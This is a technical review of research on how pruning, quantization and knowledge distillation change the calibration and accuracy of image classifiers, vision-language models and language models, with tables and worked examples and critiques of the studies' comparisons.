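### Pruning a network after training

In *Investigating Calibration and Corruption Robustness of Post-hoc Pruned Perception CNNs*, Mitra, Schwalbe and Klein (2024) found that pruning a trained network and then fine-tuning it mostly improved calibration. They trained VGG and ResNet classifiers on CIFAR-10 for 160 passes through the data, pruned them by 10% to 70%, and fine-tuned each pruned network for another 40 passes.

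Deleting individual weights lowered expected calibration error (ECE) at every level of pruning. Deleting filters, the small pattern detectors in a convolutional layer, lowered ECE or left it similar up to 50% pruning. Deleting channels, the activation maps that filters produce, did the same up to 40% in VGG-19 and 50% in ResNet-164. Beyond these levels, ECE did not rise far above the unpruned model's.

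The researchers also tested images with added noise, blur, bad weather and other distortions. At all five levels of severity, the pruned networks' ECE was similar to or lower than the original's. Pruning offered little protection, though, because the most severe distortions increased ECE by more than 400%.

Mitra and colleagues do not describe fine-tuning the original networks for the same 40 extra passes, so the improvement could come from the extra training rather than the pruning.

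Arora, Irto and colleagues (2023) used much more retraining in *Quantifying lottery tickets under label noise*. They removed 20% of the remaining weights, retrained the network, and repeated this many times. Where necessary, they reset the surviving weights to values from early in training before retraining. A sparse network that trains well from these early values is called a lottery ticket, after the idea that a large random network contains a few lucky combinations of weights.

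Arora and colleagues also scrambled some of the training labels. A large network can memorize the wrong labels, which hurts its accuracy on new data. As pruning progresses, test error first rises, then falls once the network can no longer memorize everything, often to below the full network's error. They called the network with the lowest test error the best pruned model and compared its confidence with the full network's.

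The first comparison used artificial data, for which the true probability of each answer can be calculated. The networks sorted points from overlapping clusters into two classes. The best pruned networks were almost perfectly calibrated, while the full ones were overconfident. Near the boundary between the classes, where the true probability is close to 0.5, the full network's probability was off by as much as 0.45.

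On real images with correct test labels, the full networks were again overconfident, but the pruned networks were underconfident and had higher ECE. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, ECE was 0.114 for the pruned network and 0.052 for the full one. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 0.122 and 0.101.

Label noise can produce this kind of underconfidence. If researchers shuffle a fifth of the labels in a dataset with ten equally common categories, about 82% of the images will still have the right label, because a tenth of the shuffled labels will be right by chance. A network that learned this rate exactly would give the right category a probability of 0.82 even on an easy image. If it got 95% of the correctly labeled test images right, it would be underconfident by 13 points.

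The experiments fit this explanation. When Arora and colleagues added noise to the test labels as well, the pruned networks were close to calibrated and the full ones were still overconfident. They conclude that pruned networks represent uncertainty better, which is true for the noisy labels. But on both datasets, the full network's confidence was closer to how often it was actually right.

ECE also changed direction as pruning progressed, rising slightly over the first rounds and then falling sharply. Lei and colleagues' networks showed a similar drop once they became very sparse. With correct test labels, the networks with the lowest ECE had high test error, so choosing a sparsity by ECE alone would have led to many more mistakes.

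### Calibrating before pruning

Venkatesh, Thiagarajan and colleagues (2020) suspected that the largest weights, which magnitude pruning keeps, are the ones most responsible for overconfidence. In *Calibrate and Prune*, they tested whether better calibration in the full network would lead to better lottery tickets. They tried several changes to training, including mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels. Another change used dropout to make several predictions for each image and discouraged high confidence where those predictions varied.

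The changes made little difference on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images, perhaps because small networks on easy tasks were already well calibrated. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, they improved ECE, log loss and the Brier score at every pruning level, and accuracy rose by about 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points.

The gains were larger when the researchers found a ticket on clean images and retrained it on distorted ones. For fog, frost and snow, accuracy was as much as 10 to 12 points higher than with standard lottery tickets. Images with altered contrast did not show this benefit.

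Venkatesh and colleagues compared lottery tickets (pruned subnetworks) found with ordinary training to tickets found with calibrated training. Both kinds were pruned, so the comparison doesn't show whether pruning makes a network overconfident. The researchers attribute the gains from calibrated training to a better choice of which weights to keep. But finding a lottery ticket involves retraining after every round of pruning, and if the calibration method stayed active in those rounds, it could have improved the final network's confidence estimates directly. Training the same ticket with and without the method would separate the two effects.

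### Language models with missing layers

*Don't Go Breaking My LLM* studies pruning without retraining. The researchers removed up to 16 attention layers, one at a time, from Mistral 7B, Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B and two sizes of Qwen-3, and tested every version on eight datasets. Attention layers let a model combine information from different words in its input. They first removed the layers whose output was most similar to their input, since these seemed to do the least. They measured this similarity using eight passages of web text as compression data.

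The table gives accuracy followed by ECE. ARC has multiple-choice science questions, BoolQ has yes-or-no questions about a passage, and TweetEval has tweets that the model labels as positive, neutral or negative.

| Model and test | Original | 8 layers removed | 12 removed | 16 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, ARC Easy | 0.809 / 0.077 | 0.798 / 0.089 | 0.761 / 0.107 | 0.592 / 0.205 |
| Llama-2, ARC Easy | 0.763 / 0.094 | 0.742 / 0.107 | 0.715 / 0.131 | 0.614 / 0.199 |
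| Llama-2, ARC Challenge | 0.434 / 0.366 | 0.430 / 0.358 | 0.417 / 0.383 | 0.365 / 0.436 |
| Mistral, BoolQ | 0.836 / 0.074 | 0.830 / 0.065 | 0.772 / 0.027 | 0.501 / 0.220 |
| Llama-2, BoolQ | 0.777 / 0.029 | 0.765 / 0.071 | 0.747 / 0.073 | 0.646 / 0.034 |
| Mistral, TweetEval | 0.457 / 0.195 | 0.484 / 0.205 | 0.536 / 0.055 | 0.490 / 0.076 |

On the science questions, calibration generally worsened as accuracy fell. Llama-2's results on ARC Challenge suggest that this happened because pruning reduced accuracy without lowering confidence. Accuracy plus ECE stayed between 0.79 and 0.80 for the original and all 16 pruned versions. If the model is overconfident throughout, that sum is its average confidence, which therefore stayed at about 80% while accuracy dropped from 43% to 37%.

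The researchers found that pruning could worsen calibration in 31 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. This happened on all eight datasets for Llama-2, seven each for Mistral and Llama-3, five for the smaller Qwen model and four for the larger one. They suggest that Qwen's calibration improved on the sentiment tasks because pruning lowered both its confidence and its accuracy, which narrowed the gap between them.

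The changes were irregular, which these counts don't show. Mistral's ECE on BoolQ stayed below the original model's for the first 15 removals, then jumped from 0.064 to 0.220 with the sixteenth, when accuracy fell to chance. On the same questions, Llama-2's ECE rose from 0.029 to 0.087 after 11 removals, then fell to 0.018 after 15, even though its accuracy had dropped by nine points.

A higher ECE doesn't necessarily mean more overconfidence. On Rotten Tomatoes, a set of film reviews to label as positive or negative, removing one layer from Llama-2 raised its accuracy from 0.623 to 0.780 and its ECE from 0.080 to 0.192. On the same reviews, removing three layers from Mistral lowered its accuracy from 0.858 to 0.735 and its ECE from 0.226 to 0.085.

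Both models were probably underconfident on these reviews. Accuracy minus ECE is between 0.62 and 0.65 for the original Mistral and every version with up to nine layers removed. That would happen if Mistral's confidence stayed near 0.64 while its accuracy varied above that level. If so, its calibration improved only because it got more reviews wrong.

Stable accuracy can also be misleading. On SST-2, another set of positive and negative reviews, Llama-2's accuracy was exactly 0.491 in 15 of its 16 pruned versions, while its ECE ranged from 0.297 to 0.391. An unchanging score near one half suggests that the model gave almost every review the same label, which left its accuracy little room to fall.

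ECE fluctuated most on tasks with short answers, such as sentiment labels. According to the researchers, this is because confidence in a one-word answer depends on very few token probabilities, while a longer answer averages out some of the errors. They used one prompt per dataset, so a different wording might change the pattern. They caution that removing individual weights, as methods such as SparseGPT and Wanda do, may affect confidence differently from removing whole layers.

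### Why the experiments disagree

The training method probably explains part of the disagreement. Lei and colleagues cite *Can You Win Everything with a Lottery Ticket?* (Tianlong Chen and others, 2022), which found that at 79% sparsity, lottery tickets were better calibrated than the full network, while sparse training brought no improvement. Lei and colleagues point out that a lottery ticket starts as a full network and gets another round of training after every cut. A network that is sparse from the start gets neither advantage. Lottery tickets therefore receive much more training, and a fair comparison would have to equalize the amount of training.

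Arora and colleagues found that their pruned networks were underconfident, whereas another group had found a pruned ResNet-50 overconfident on CIFAR-100. They mention retraining and label noise as possible reasons for the difference. Label noise is a convincing explanation for the underconfidence, but it cannot explain the improved calibration found by Mitra and colleagues, who did not add label noise.

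A given percentage of sparsity also means different things in different networks. Arora and colleagues pruned fully connected networks of several sizes on MNIST. The best version of a network with 45,200 weights kept 6,061 of them (87% sparsity), while the best version of one with 8.8 million weights kept 17,094 (99.8% sparsity). At 95% sparsity, the first network would have too few weights and the second would have far more than it needed. Percentages can also refer to different parts of a network. In ResNet-110, Mitra and colleagues removed 70% of the filters in certain layers of the first stage and left the rest of the network unpruned.

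Calibration may depend more on how many weights a network has than on whether it was pruned to that size. On the artificial data, Arora and colleagues also trained small networks that they never pruned, and the best of these were about as well calibrated as the best pruned ones. If the same holds for real images, pruning improves calibration simply by limiting how much a network can memorize. Comparing each pruned classifier with an unpruned one of the same size would test this.

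Accuracy is the hardest difference to remove, because pruning almost always changes it, but some of the language model results come close to a controlled comparison. On TweetEval, Llama-2 had an accuracy of 0.472 with three layers removed and 0.474 with ten removed, but its ECE rose from 0.050 to 0.191. Mistral had an accuracy of 0.457 in its original form and 0.455 with nine layers removed, while its ECE rose from 0.195 to 0.326. The test had 2,000 tweets, so differences in ECE this large are unlikely to be noise. In these cases, pruning changed how confident the models were or which answers they were confident about.

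A lower ECE can be a poor reason to prefer a sparser model if that model is much less accurate. Wide-ResNet-22-2 had half the ECE at 99% sparsity as at 80%, but it misclassified about one image in six, up from one in fourteen at 80%.

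## Does quantization make models overconfident?

Quantization tends to make language models more overconfident when it lowers their accuracy, because their confidence usually doesn't fall by as much. Accuracy and confidence barely change at 8 bits, but at 3 bits a small model can do no better than guessing and still have high confidence. The effect is less predictable in models that match images with text, some of which become better calibrated at lower precision.

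### Early results at 4 bits

Proskurina, Brun and colleagues (2024), in *When Quantization Affects Confidence of Large Language Models?*, ran an early test on 13 language models from the OPT, BLOOM, LLaMA and Mistral families. They used GPTQ to round the weights to 4 bits, with 128 passages of web text as compression data, and tested each model on six multiple-choice benchmarks. The table gives results for HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible of four endings to a passage. Arrows run from the original model to the 4-bit one, and all figures are percentages.

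| Model | Accuracy of original | Average confidence | Confidence when wrong | Probability of the true answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 61.3 | 96.9 → 96.9 | 95.0 → 95.1 | 61.1 → 59.7 |
| LLaMA 7B | 56.9 | 96.8 → 96.5 | 95.3 → 95.1 | 56.8 → 53.7 |
| OPT 6.7B | 50.5 | 96.5 → 96.5 | 95.6 → 95.6 | 50.4 → 49.8 |
| BLOOM 7.1B | 46.5 | 96.3 → 96.3 | 95.6 → 95.6 | 46.2 → 45.2 |

The models were overconfident by 36 to 50 percentage points before quantization, and quantization changed their average confidence by at most 0.3 points.

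The last column fell for every model, which Proskurina and colleagues describe as a loss of confidence in the true answer. This can happen without the model losing confidence in its own answer. Suppose a model gives the right ending a probability of 0.96, and after rounding it gives 0.96 to a wrong ending instead. Its confidence hasn't changed, but the probability of the true answer has dropped to 0.04 or less. If one answer in thirty changed from right to wrong in this way, the last column would fall by about 3.1 points, as it did for LLaMA, and the model would be more overconfident because it would be equally confident but less accurate.

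Confidence was probably so high on HellaSwag because the researchers multiplied the probabilities of all the tokens in an ending without correcting for length, which compounds small differences in probability. For example, if each of an ending's 30 tokens is 10% more probable than the matching token in its only rival, that ending gets a confidence of about 95%. Confidence in wrong answers was much lower on tasks with short answers. It was 72% to 76% on the science questions of ARC Easy and roughly 61% to 75% on the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ. On ARC Easy, quantization lowered average confidence in 12 of the 13 models.

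Calibration error usually rose after quantization. For LLaMA on HellaSwag it went from 0.378 to 0.419, but for the smallest OPT model on BoolQ it fell from 0.301 to 0.267. The reported errors are hard to interpret because some can't be ordinary expected calibration error (ECE). On XStory, a test of choosing the right ending to a story, the original Mistral had an average confidence of 95% and an accuracy of 79%. ECE can't be smaller than the gap between the two, 0.16, but the reported error was 0.048. This may be because the paper's appendix groups predictions by the probability of the true answer instead of the chosen one. Comparing average confidence with accuracy directly is safer.

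Proskurina and colleagues also grouped answers by the original model's confidence and found that quantization changed confidence most where it was initially low. The shape of the softmax curve would produce this pattern even if logit errors were the same size at every confidence level. Quantizing a model to 4 bits may therefore move some uncertain answers across a confidence threshold, while the original's near-certain mistakes mostly stay near-certain.

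Larger models generally stayed closer to their originals. LLaMA was an exception, and changed more than other models of about the same size.

### Newer language models, from 8 bits down to 3

Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, tested Phi-2, Llama-2 7B, Mistral 7B and two sizes of Qwen 2.5 at 8 and 4 bits on five datasets. Average confidence was slightly lower at 4 bits in most cases. The largest drop was 13%, for Llama-2 on toxic comment detection. Its accuracy there fell by 14%, so the gap between confidence and accuracy probably changed little.

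Calibration error followed no consistent pattern across models, and Singh and Sajjad call the overall effect minor. Error rose or stayed the same in the Qwen models and tended to fall in Mistral. Llama-2 was better calibrated at 8 bits but gave mixed results at 4, while Phi-2 was stable at 4 bits and erratic at 8. If rounding error were driving these changes, they should have been larger at 4 bits than at 8 in every model, but Phi-2 showed the opposite. Its erratic results suggest that many of the differences were small enough to depend on which questions were tested.

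Other evidence suggests that quantization worsens calibration somewhat more often than not. In *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models*, standard 4-bit methods raised ECE in 58% to 67% of model and dataset combinations. *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026) investigates differences between fields of knowledge, which an average over all questions can hide.

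Khan, L and Misri (2026), in *Bits or permutations?*, show most clearly how the damage grows as precision falls. They rounded each weight in two small Qwen3 models to the nearest allowed value, setting the spacing between values separately for every group of 64 weights. Each model answered 1,200 multiple-choice questions, with the options in eight different orders. They measured confidence as the rescaled probability of the chosen letter.

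| Model | Bits | Confidence | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 16 | 0.676 | 0.494 | 0.182 | 0.687 |
| | 8 | 0.670 | 0.487 | 0.183 | 0.683 |
| | 6 | 0.679 | 0.512 | 0.167 | 0.686 |
| | 4 | 0.683 | 0.351 | 0.332 | 0.560 |
| | 3 | 0.767 | 0.254 | 0.514 | 0.499 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 16 | 0.914 | 0.674 | 0.240 | 0.777 |
| | 8 | 0.910 | 0.670 | 0.240 | 0.778 |
| | 6 | 0.926 | 0.683 | 0.242 | 0.782 |
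| | 4 | 0.902 | 0.618 | 0.284 | 0.750 |
| | 3 | 0.617 | 0.266 | 0.351 | 0.495 |

Rounding to 8 bits changed expected calibration error (ECE) by no more than 0.001. At 4 bits, the smaller model's accuracy fell by 14.3 points while its confidence rose by 0.7 points, so its overconfidence grew by 15 points. The larger model's accuracy fell by 5.6 points and its confidence by 1.2 points, so its overconfidence grew by 4.4 points. In both models, the increase in ECE matched the increase in overconfidence.

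At 3 bits, both models were close to the 25% accuracy of random guessing, and their confidence no longer separated right answers from wrong ones. But the smaller model's confidence rose to 77%, while the larger model's fell to 62%.

The smaller model's confidence held up partly because it had begun to favor option A, which it chose 78% of the time at 4 bits, regardless of which answer was listed there. To test the effect of position, Khan and colleagues averaged the probabilities over four orders, so that each option appeared once under each letter. This lowered the 4-bit model's confidence from 68% to 39% and raised its accuracy from 35% to 48%.

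Rescaling the probabilities of the four answer letters to sum to 100% also hid some of the damage. The original 1.7-billion-parameter model put 73% of its next-token probability on those letters, but the 3-bit version put only 7.6% there, so a rescaled confidence of 62% corresponds to roughly 5% of the full probability. The letters' total probability isn't a reliable sign of damage, though, because at 4 bits it rose to 83% while accuracy fell.

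The damage from quantization depends on more than the number of bits. When Khan and colleagues replaced the 4-bit rounding error with random noise of the same size, the larger model's accuracy fell to 50%, compared with 62% under rounding. The smaller model's accuracy was 39% with one draw of noise and 33% with another. These models are also tiny, and rounding to the nearest value is the simplest quantization method. More careful methods lose less accuracy at 4 bits, so the overconfidence in the table is probably near the high end for that precision.

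### The best precision for a fixed amount of memory

When memory is limited, an engineer can choose between a small model with precise weights and a larger one with coarser weights. Ayadi, Daróczi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models*, compared models that use similar amounts of memory, such as Qwen3-4B at 8 bits (4.1 gigabytes) and Qwen3-8B at 4 bits (3.8 gigabytes).

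They tested models from the LLaMA-3, Qwen3 and OPT families, with up to 70 billion parameters and up to six quantization methods, mainly on questions that need a short written answer. They concluded that 4 bits generally offers the best balance of accuracy, reliability and memory. They reason that a 4-bit model stays close to its original, as measured by KL divergence, while halving the bits per parameter makes room for twice as many parameters. At 2 bits, the model changes too much for extra parameters to compensate. At 3 bits, the change was large in a 1-billion-parameter model but smaller in an 8-billion-parameter one.

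This result supports choosing a larger 4-bit model over a smaller 8-bit one. It does not show that quantizing a model to 4 bits improves its calibration, although Ayadi and colleagues report that 4-bit models often matched or beat their originals on these measures.

They also describe a peak in reliability at moderate model sizes, but much of that peak comes from the original models. One of their metrics, the AUROC of entropy (the spread of the model's token probabilities), measures discrimination, not calibration. On trivia questions, the unquantized LLaMA-3 models scored as follows.

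| Parameters | Accuracy | AUROC of entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.338 | 0.683 |
| 3 billion | 0.549 | 0.722 |
| 8 billion | 0.691 | 0.715 |
| 70 billion | 0.728 | 0.503 |

The largest model's uncertainty was almost useless on this test before quantization, so a curve through models of different sizes would peak in the middle even if none were quantized.

Ayadi and colleagues measured calibration with the Brier score, comparing the model's probabilities for every token in the vocabulary with the token in a reference answer. This measure mixes calibration with accuracy, and a correct answer can score badly if its wording differs from the reference.

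### Models that match images with text

The strongest case that quantization can help comes from vision-language models such as CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images with captions. CLIP has one network that turns an image into a vector $u$ and another that turns text into a vector $v$. To classify a photograph, it compares the image's vector with the vector for each category name. The logit for category $k$ is

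$$z_k = s\,\frac{u \cdot v_k}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v_k\rVert}$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the vectors, and $s$ is the logit scale, a single number the model learns during training. Suppose the cosines for two categories are 0.27 and 0.25 and the scale is 100. The margin is then 2, and the confidence is 0.88. If rounding narrows the difference between the cosines to 0.015, confidence falls to 0.82 unless someone raises the scale.

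Bouguerra, Montoya and colleagues (2025), in *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable*, applied 16 quantization methods to 10 such models and ran more than 700,000 evaluations. They stored activations at 8 bits and weights at 8, 6 or 4 bits. They quantized only the image network in some versions and both networks in others.

In nearly 40% of the evaluations with 8-bit weights, the quantized model had a lower ECE than the original. That percentage is not the chance that quantization will improve the calibration of an engineer's own model. It comes from 20,160 evaluations, but these cover only ten original models, each combined with every method, two choices of networks to quantize, three sources of compression data, three random seeds and seven test sets. Including more of the weaker methods would have changed the percentage.

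Accuracy and ECE improved together in only 8.5% of the evaluations. In about three-quarters of the evaluations where ECE fell, accuracy did not improve.

The results depended heavily on the training data. Models trained on curated collections, such as the one OpenAI assembled for CLIP, often became better calibrated after quantization. In models trained on LAION, a much noisier collection of images and captions from the web, ECE rose by 49% on average. Quantizing both the text and image networks was riskier than quantizing the image network alone, and was associated with a 98% increase in ECE when post-training methods were used. Methods that included training reduced ECE by 5% on average, compared with the original models.

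Bouguerra and colleagues attribute the damage from text quantization to the logit scale, which no longer suits the cosines when both vectors contain errors. Another likely cause is that the same text errors affect every image. An error in the vector for "wolf" changes the "wolf" logit each time, which biases the model toward or away from that category, and changing the scale cannot correct this bias.

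### Why the training data might matter

According to Bouguerra and colleagues, rounding noise improved the calibration of the models trained on curated data by reducing overconfidence. But their plots of confidence against accuracy show that those models were underconfident before quantization, while the LAION models were overconfident. Lowering confidence should therefore have made calibration worse for the curated models and better for the LAION models, which is the reverse of what they found.

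A small loss of accuracy would fit the results better. For example, two models might each be right 80% of the time, one with an average confidence of 76% and the other with 84%. If quantization lowers the accuracy of both by 1.5 points and leaves their confidence unchanged, the gap between confidence and accuracy shrinks from 4 points to 2.5 in the underconfident model and grows from 4 points to 5.5 in the overconfident one. Confidence has not become a better guide to which answers are correct in either model.

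This explanation would also account for the many evaluations in which ECE fell but accuracy did not rise. It is still a conjecture, because some methods may have raised confidence instead. Reporting the change in average confidence beside the change in accuracy for each model would show whether the explanation is correct.

### Does rounding filter out fine detail?

As a broader explanation for their results, Bouguerra and colleagues propose that quantization acts as a filter that suppresses fine-grained features and makes the model rely on coarse, robust ones such as overall shape.

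To test this, they took the image vectors that the original model produced for a large set of photographs and found the directions in which those vectors vary. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, ranks these directions from the most variation to the least. Along each direction $d_k$, they compared the strength of the original signal with the strength of the quantization error:

$$\text{SQNR}_k = 10\log_{10}\frac{\text{average of }\bigl((x-\mu)\cdot d_k\bigr)^2}{\text{average of }\bigl((x-x_Q)\cdot d_k\bigr)^2}$$

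Here $x$ is the original vector for an image, $x_Q$ is its quantized version and $\mu$ is the average original vector. A high ratio means that quantization preserves the signal well. The ratio fell steadily from the strongest directions to the weakest.

That decline is weak evidence that rounding acts as a filter, because any error spread evenly over the directions would produce it. Suppose the signal has a strength of 100 along one direction and 1 along another, and rounding adds error with a strength of 1 along both. The ratio of signal to error is then 20 decibels in the strong direction and 0 in the weak one. A filter would also remove the weak directions, but rounding only adds noise to them, and the model still uses them to classify images after post-training quantization.

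A further experiment adds support for the idea that training with quantization concentrates useful information in the strongest directions. The researchers recalculated the directions for quantized versions of one CLIP model and classified images using only some of the directions at a time. The quantized versions were more accurate than the original with the eight or so strongest directions, but less accurate with the directions beyond the 64th.

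Weak directions in the model's vectors may not correspond to fine details in the photograph, however. Bouguerra and colleagues base the connection on earlier research and on how the models behave on altered images. Quantization improved a measure of robustness to artificial corruptions, such as noise and blur, by an average of 8.9%. It reduced accuracy on sketches, artistic renditions and unusually difficult photographs, where fine distinctions may matter more. Simple post-training quantization also made models depend more on backgrounds. It widened the relative accuracy gap between animals in expected and unexpected surroundings by 2.6 points with 8-bit weights and by 12.5 points with 4-bit weights.

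These results are consistent with a loss of fine detail, but the corruptions also included changes in brightness and contrast, which affect coarse features too. More importantly, the tests of the strong and weak directions measured accuracy and signal strength, not confidence, so they don't show that losing the weak directions improves calibration.

One way to test whether filtering out weak directions improves calibration is to delete them from an original model's vectors, without any rounding, and then measure ECE. Rotation methods offer another test. They multiply the weights and activations by a matrix that spreads unusually large values over many dimensions, then undo the rotation so that the calculation is unchanged apart from rounding. The largest value sets the spacing between representable numbers, so reducing that value makes rounding finer. For example, rotating the vector (8,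 0) by 45 degrees gives about (5.7, 5.7), which allows the spacing to shrink by nearly 30%. Rotation methods preserved more of the weak directions, so if filtering improves calibration, they should improve it less than methods that destroy those directions.

### What refitting the logit scale did

Bouguerra and colleagues also refitted the logit scale after quantization, using the same 1,000 image-caption pairs that they had used to quantize the model. This is equivalent to temperature scaling, because replacing the scale $s$ with $s'$ divides all the logits by a temperature of $s/s'$.

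With the refitted scale, the fully quantized models had an average ECE of 0.011, compared with 0.069 for the original models. The researchers present this as a large advantage for the quantized models, but only those models had a refitted scale. The improvement could therefore come from quantization, refitting or both.

Their other results suggest that refitting produced most of the drop in ECE. Before refitting, training with quantization had reduced ECE by about 5%, which would lower the original average of 0.069 to about 0.066. Refitting would then account for the rest of the drop, to 0.011, or roughly 95% of the total. This estimate is rough because the averages may not cover exactly the same models and methods.

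Refitting can produce improvements of this size without any quantization, as temperature scaling did for the ConvNeXt that Hekler and colleagues tested.

Bouguerra and colleagues defend the comparison by noting that the original models learned their scales from the entire pre-training dataset. That is far more data than 1,000 pairs, but the models were learning to match those same images and captions at the time. Temperature scaling uses held-out examples because a network usually performs better on its training data than on new data. A fair comparison would also refit the scales of the original models on the same 1,000 pairs. If their ECE also fell to about 0.011, quantization would not have affected calibration once the scale was right.

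The experiment shows that changing one number can leave a heavily quantized model well calibrated on average. Refitting that number worked better with CC3M, a curated set of captioned images, than with a noisier collection. The models with the highest ECE after quantization also improved the most. Bouguerra and colleagues take this as evidence that quantization had made the old scale obsolete, but some of this pattern is unavoidable, because a model with an ECE of 0.02 cannot improve by more than 0.02.

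### Building the rounding into training

Rounding complicates quantization-aware training because training normally relies on calculating how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, and a small change usually leaves the rounded weight the same. The usual solution is to ignore the rounding when calculating how to change the weights. Learned step size quantization, one of the methods that Bouguerra and colleagues tested, also learns the spacing between representable values.

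Such training favors weights that still work after small disturbances. The researchers give an invented example in which one setting of the weights has a loss of 5.0 at full precision, but rounding raises it to 19.4. Another setting starts at 13.0 and rises only to 13.8, so it is the better choice for a quantized model.

In the experiments, training made quantization less likely to fail but did not guarantee success. A run counted as a failure if it lost more than 5% of the original model's accuracy.

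| Method | Runs that failed |
|---|---|
| All post-training methods | 44.1% |
| All methods with training | 25.0% |
| Simple post-training rounding | 62.0% |
| Post-training rounding with rotation | 5.6% |
| Training only small added matrices (LoRA) | 42.4% |
| Rotation with learned step sizes | 0.0% |

Rotation without training failed far less often than the average method with training, so the choice of method can matter more than whether the model is retrained. These failures were in accuracy, but losing accuracy usually increases overconfidence.

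Training also weakens the link between how close a quantized model's image vectors stay to the original's and how accurate the model is. The correlation between closeness and accuracy was 0.32 with post-training methods and −0.03 with training. Among the quantized models that were more accurate than their originals, it was −0.32, so the larger gains tended to come from models whose vectors had moved further away.

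The quantized models had extra training on 1,000 image-caption pairs, but the original models they were compared with did not, so it is unclear how much of the 5% reduction in ECE came from lower precision. Giving the originals the same training without rounding would separate the effect of the training from the effect of lower precision.

Ayadi and colleagues tested EfficientQAT on language models. This method trains the model one block at a time, then adjusts the spacing of the rounded values across the whole model. At 2 bits, it gave better accuracy and more reliable uncertainty estimates than post-training methods, but 2-bit models still performed worse than those with more bits. They tried only this training method on LLaMA models, so its success at 2 bits may not carry over to other forms of training.

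### When lower precision is harmless, harmful or helpful

Storing a language model's weights at 8 bits usually doesn't harm its calibration. The vision-language models tested also had 8-bit activations, and some became much worse calibrated, so not every 8-bit model can be assumed to stay well calibrated.

At 4 bits, the main thing to check is the effect on accuracy. If a model is overconfident, even a small drop in accuracy makes calibration worse unless confidence also falls. Such drops are less likely with larger models and more careful rounding. At 3 bits and below, simple rounding can reduce a small model to guessing while it still appears confident, so its confidence can't be used to detect the failure.

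Lower precision can improve the ECE of an underconfident model, but temperature scaling is a better way to do this because it can correct the original model's confidence without adding mistakes. Quantization is more useful for saving memory and increasing speed, and a 4-bit model that keeps its accuracy can do both with little harm to calibration.

Any confidence threshold should be set again on the quantized model. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) tested a system that declines to answer when it is too uncertain, with a target of no more than 10% errors. With a separate threshold for 16, 8 and 4 bits, three language models stayed within the target at every precision. Quantization affected the share of questions answered more than the error rate.

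## Does a distilled student inherit its teacher's calibration?

A distilled student tends to inherit its teacher's confidence, but not always the accuracy that justified it. If the teacher is well calibrated and the student learns from its full set of probabilities, even a much smaller student can be well calibrated. Students become overconfident when their training targets are more certain than they should be. This can happen when the teacher is overconfident, when the student learns only from the teacher's top answer, or when the teacher sees a solution that the student never sees.

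### What the distillation loss rewards

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, a study led by Apple, give the usual loss for training a student language model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KD}} = -\tau^2 \sum_a p_a \log q_a$$

Here $p_a$ and $q_a$ are the probabilities the teacher and the student give to token $a$ when both models' logits are divided by a temperature $\tau$. The factor $\tau^2$ keeps the training signal at roughly the same strength when the temperature changes. For a fixed teacher, minimizing this loss is equivalent to minimizing the KL divergence from the teacher to the student, so the loss is lowest when the two models give identical probabilities.

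The temperature used in distillation does not by itself make the student less confident, because it applies to both models. With logits of 3, 1 and 0, a teacher at temperature 4 gives its top answer a probability of 0.48. A student that matches the teacher's probabilities at the same temperature must have the same gaps between its logits, so at temperature 1 both models give that answer a probability of 0.84. If an engineer divided only the teacher's logits by 4, the student would learn a confidence of 0.48.

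If training also uses the true labels, the distillation loss has weight $\lambda$ and the label loss has weight $1-\lambda$. At temperature 1, this is equivalent to training on a weighted average of the teacher's probabilities and the label. Suppose a teacher assigns probability 0.8 to answers that are right only 60% of the time, and $\lambda$ is 0.9. A student that cannot memorize individual labels learns to assign 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.78, so the labels remove only a tenth of the overconfidence. If the student can memorize the labels, it may instead become more confident, because each label puts all of its probability on one answer.

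A student that fits its targets perfectly is therefore calibrated to those targets, whether or not they are true.

### All the probabilities or only the top answer

Suppose a calibrated teacher faces many questions with two possible answers, and on each of them it gives its first choice a probability of 0.6. Its first choice is right 60% of the time. If the student trains on the full probabilities and gives that answer a probability $q$, its loss is

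$$-0.6\log q - 0.4\log(1-q),$$

which is lowest at $q = 0.6$. If the student sees only the teacher's first choice, the loss is $-\log q$, which keeps falling until $q$ reaches 1. The student then answers with complete confidence and is still right 60% of the time.

Engineers can also train the student on answers the teacher generates. The student's calibration then depends on how those answers are sampled. Suppose the teacher gives its most likely next word a probability of 0.6. If the answers are sampled from the teacher's own probabilities, that word appears in 60% of the training examples and the student learns to give it a probability of 0.6. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them, which raises the word's share of the examples above 60%.

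| What the student trains on | Confidence it learns | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher's full probabilities | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Answers sampled at temperature 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Answers sampled at temperature 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.09 |
| The teacher's first choice only | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

An experiment by Busbridge and colleagues closely matches the first and last rows. They trained students with 198 million parameters to predict the next token of English web text, using teachers of several sizes. Some students learned from the teacher's full probabilities and others from its top token alone. The students saw no true labels, and the distillation temperature was 1. The teachers were very well calibrated, with an ECE between 0.004 and 0.006.

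Students that learned from the teacher's full probabilities were well calibrated on real text, apart from small deviations at very low and very high confidence. Students that learned from only the teacher's top token were overconfident and had a high ECE. Their ECE was lower with larger teachers, probably because a larger teacher's top token is right more often.

The researchers then increased the training text from about 4 billion tokens to 128 billion. This lowered the ECE of students trained on the teacher's full probabilities and raised the ECE of those trained on only the top tokens. The top-token students got worse because more training brought them closer to targets that were wrong. If they had been overconfident because they had learned their targets badly, more training should have helped.

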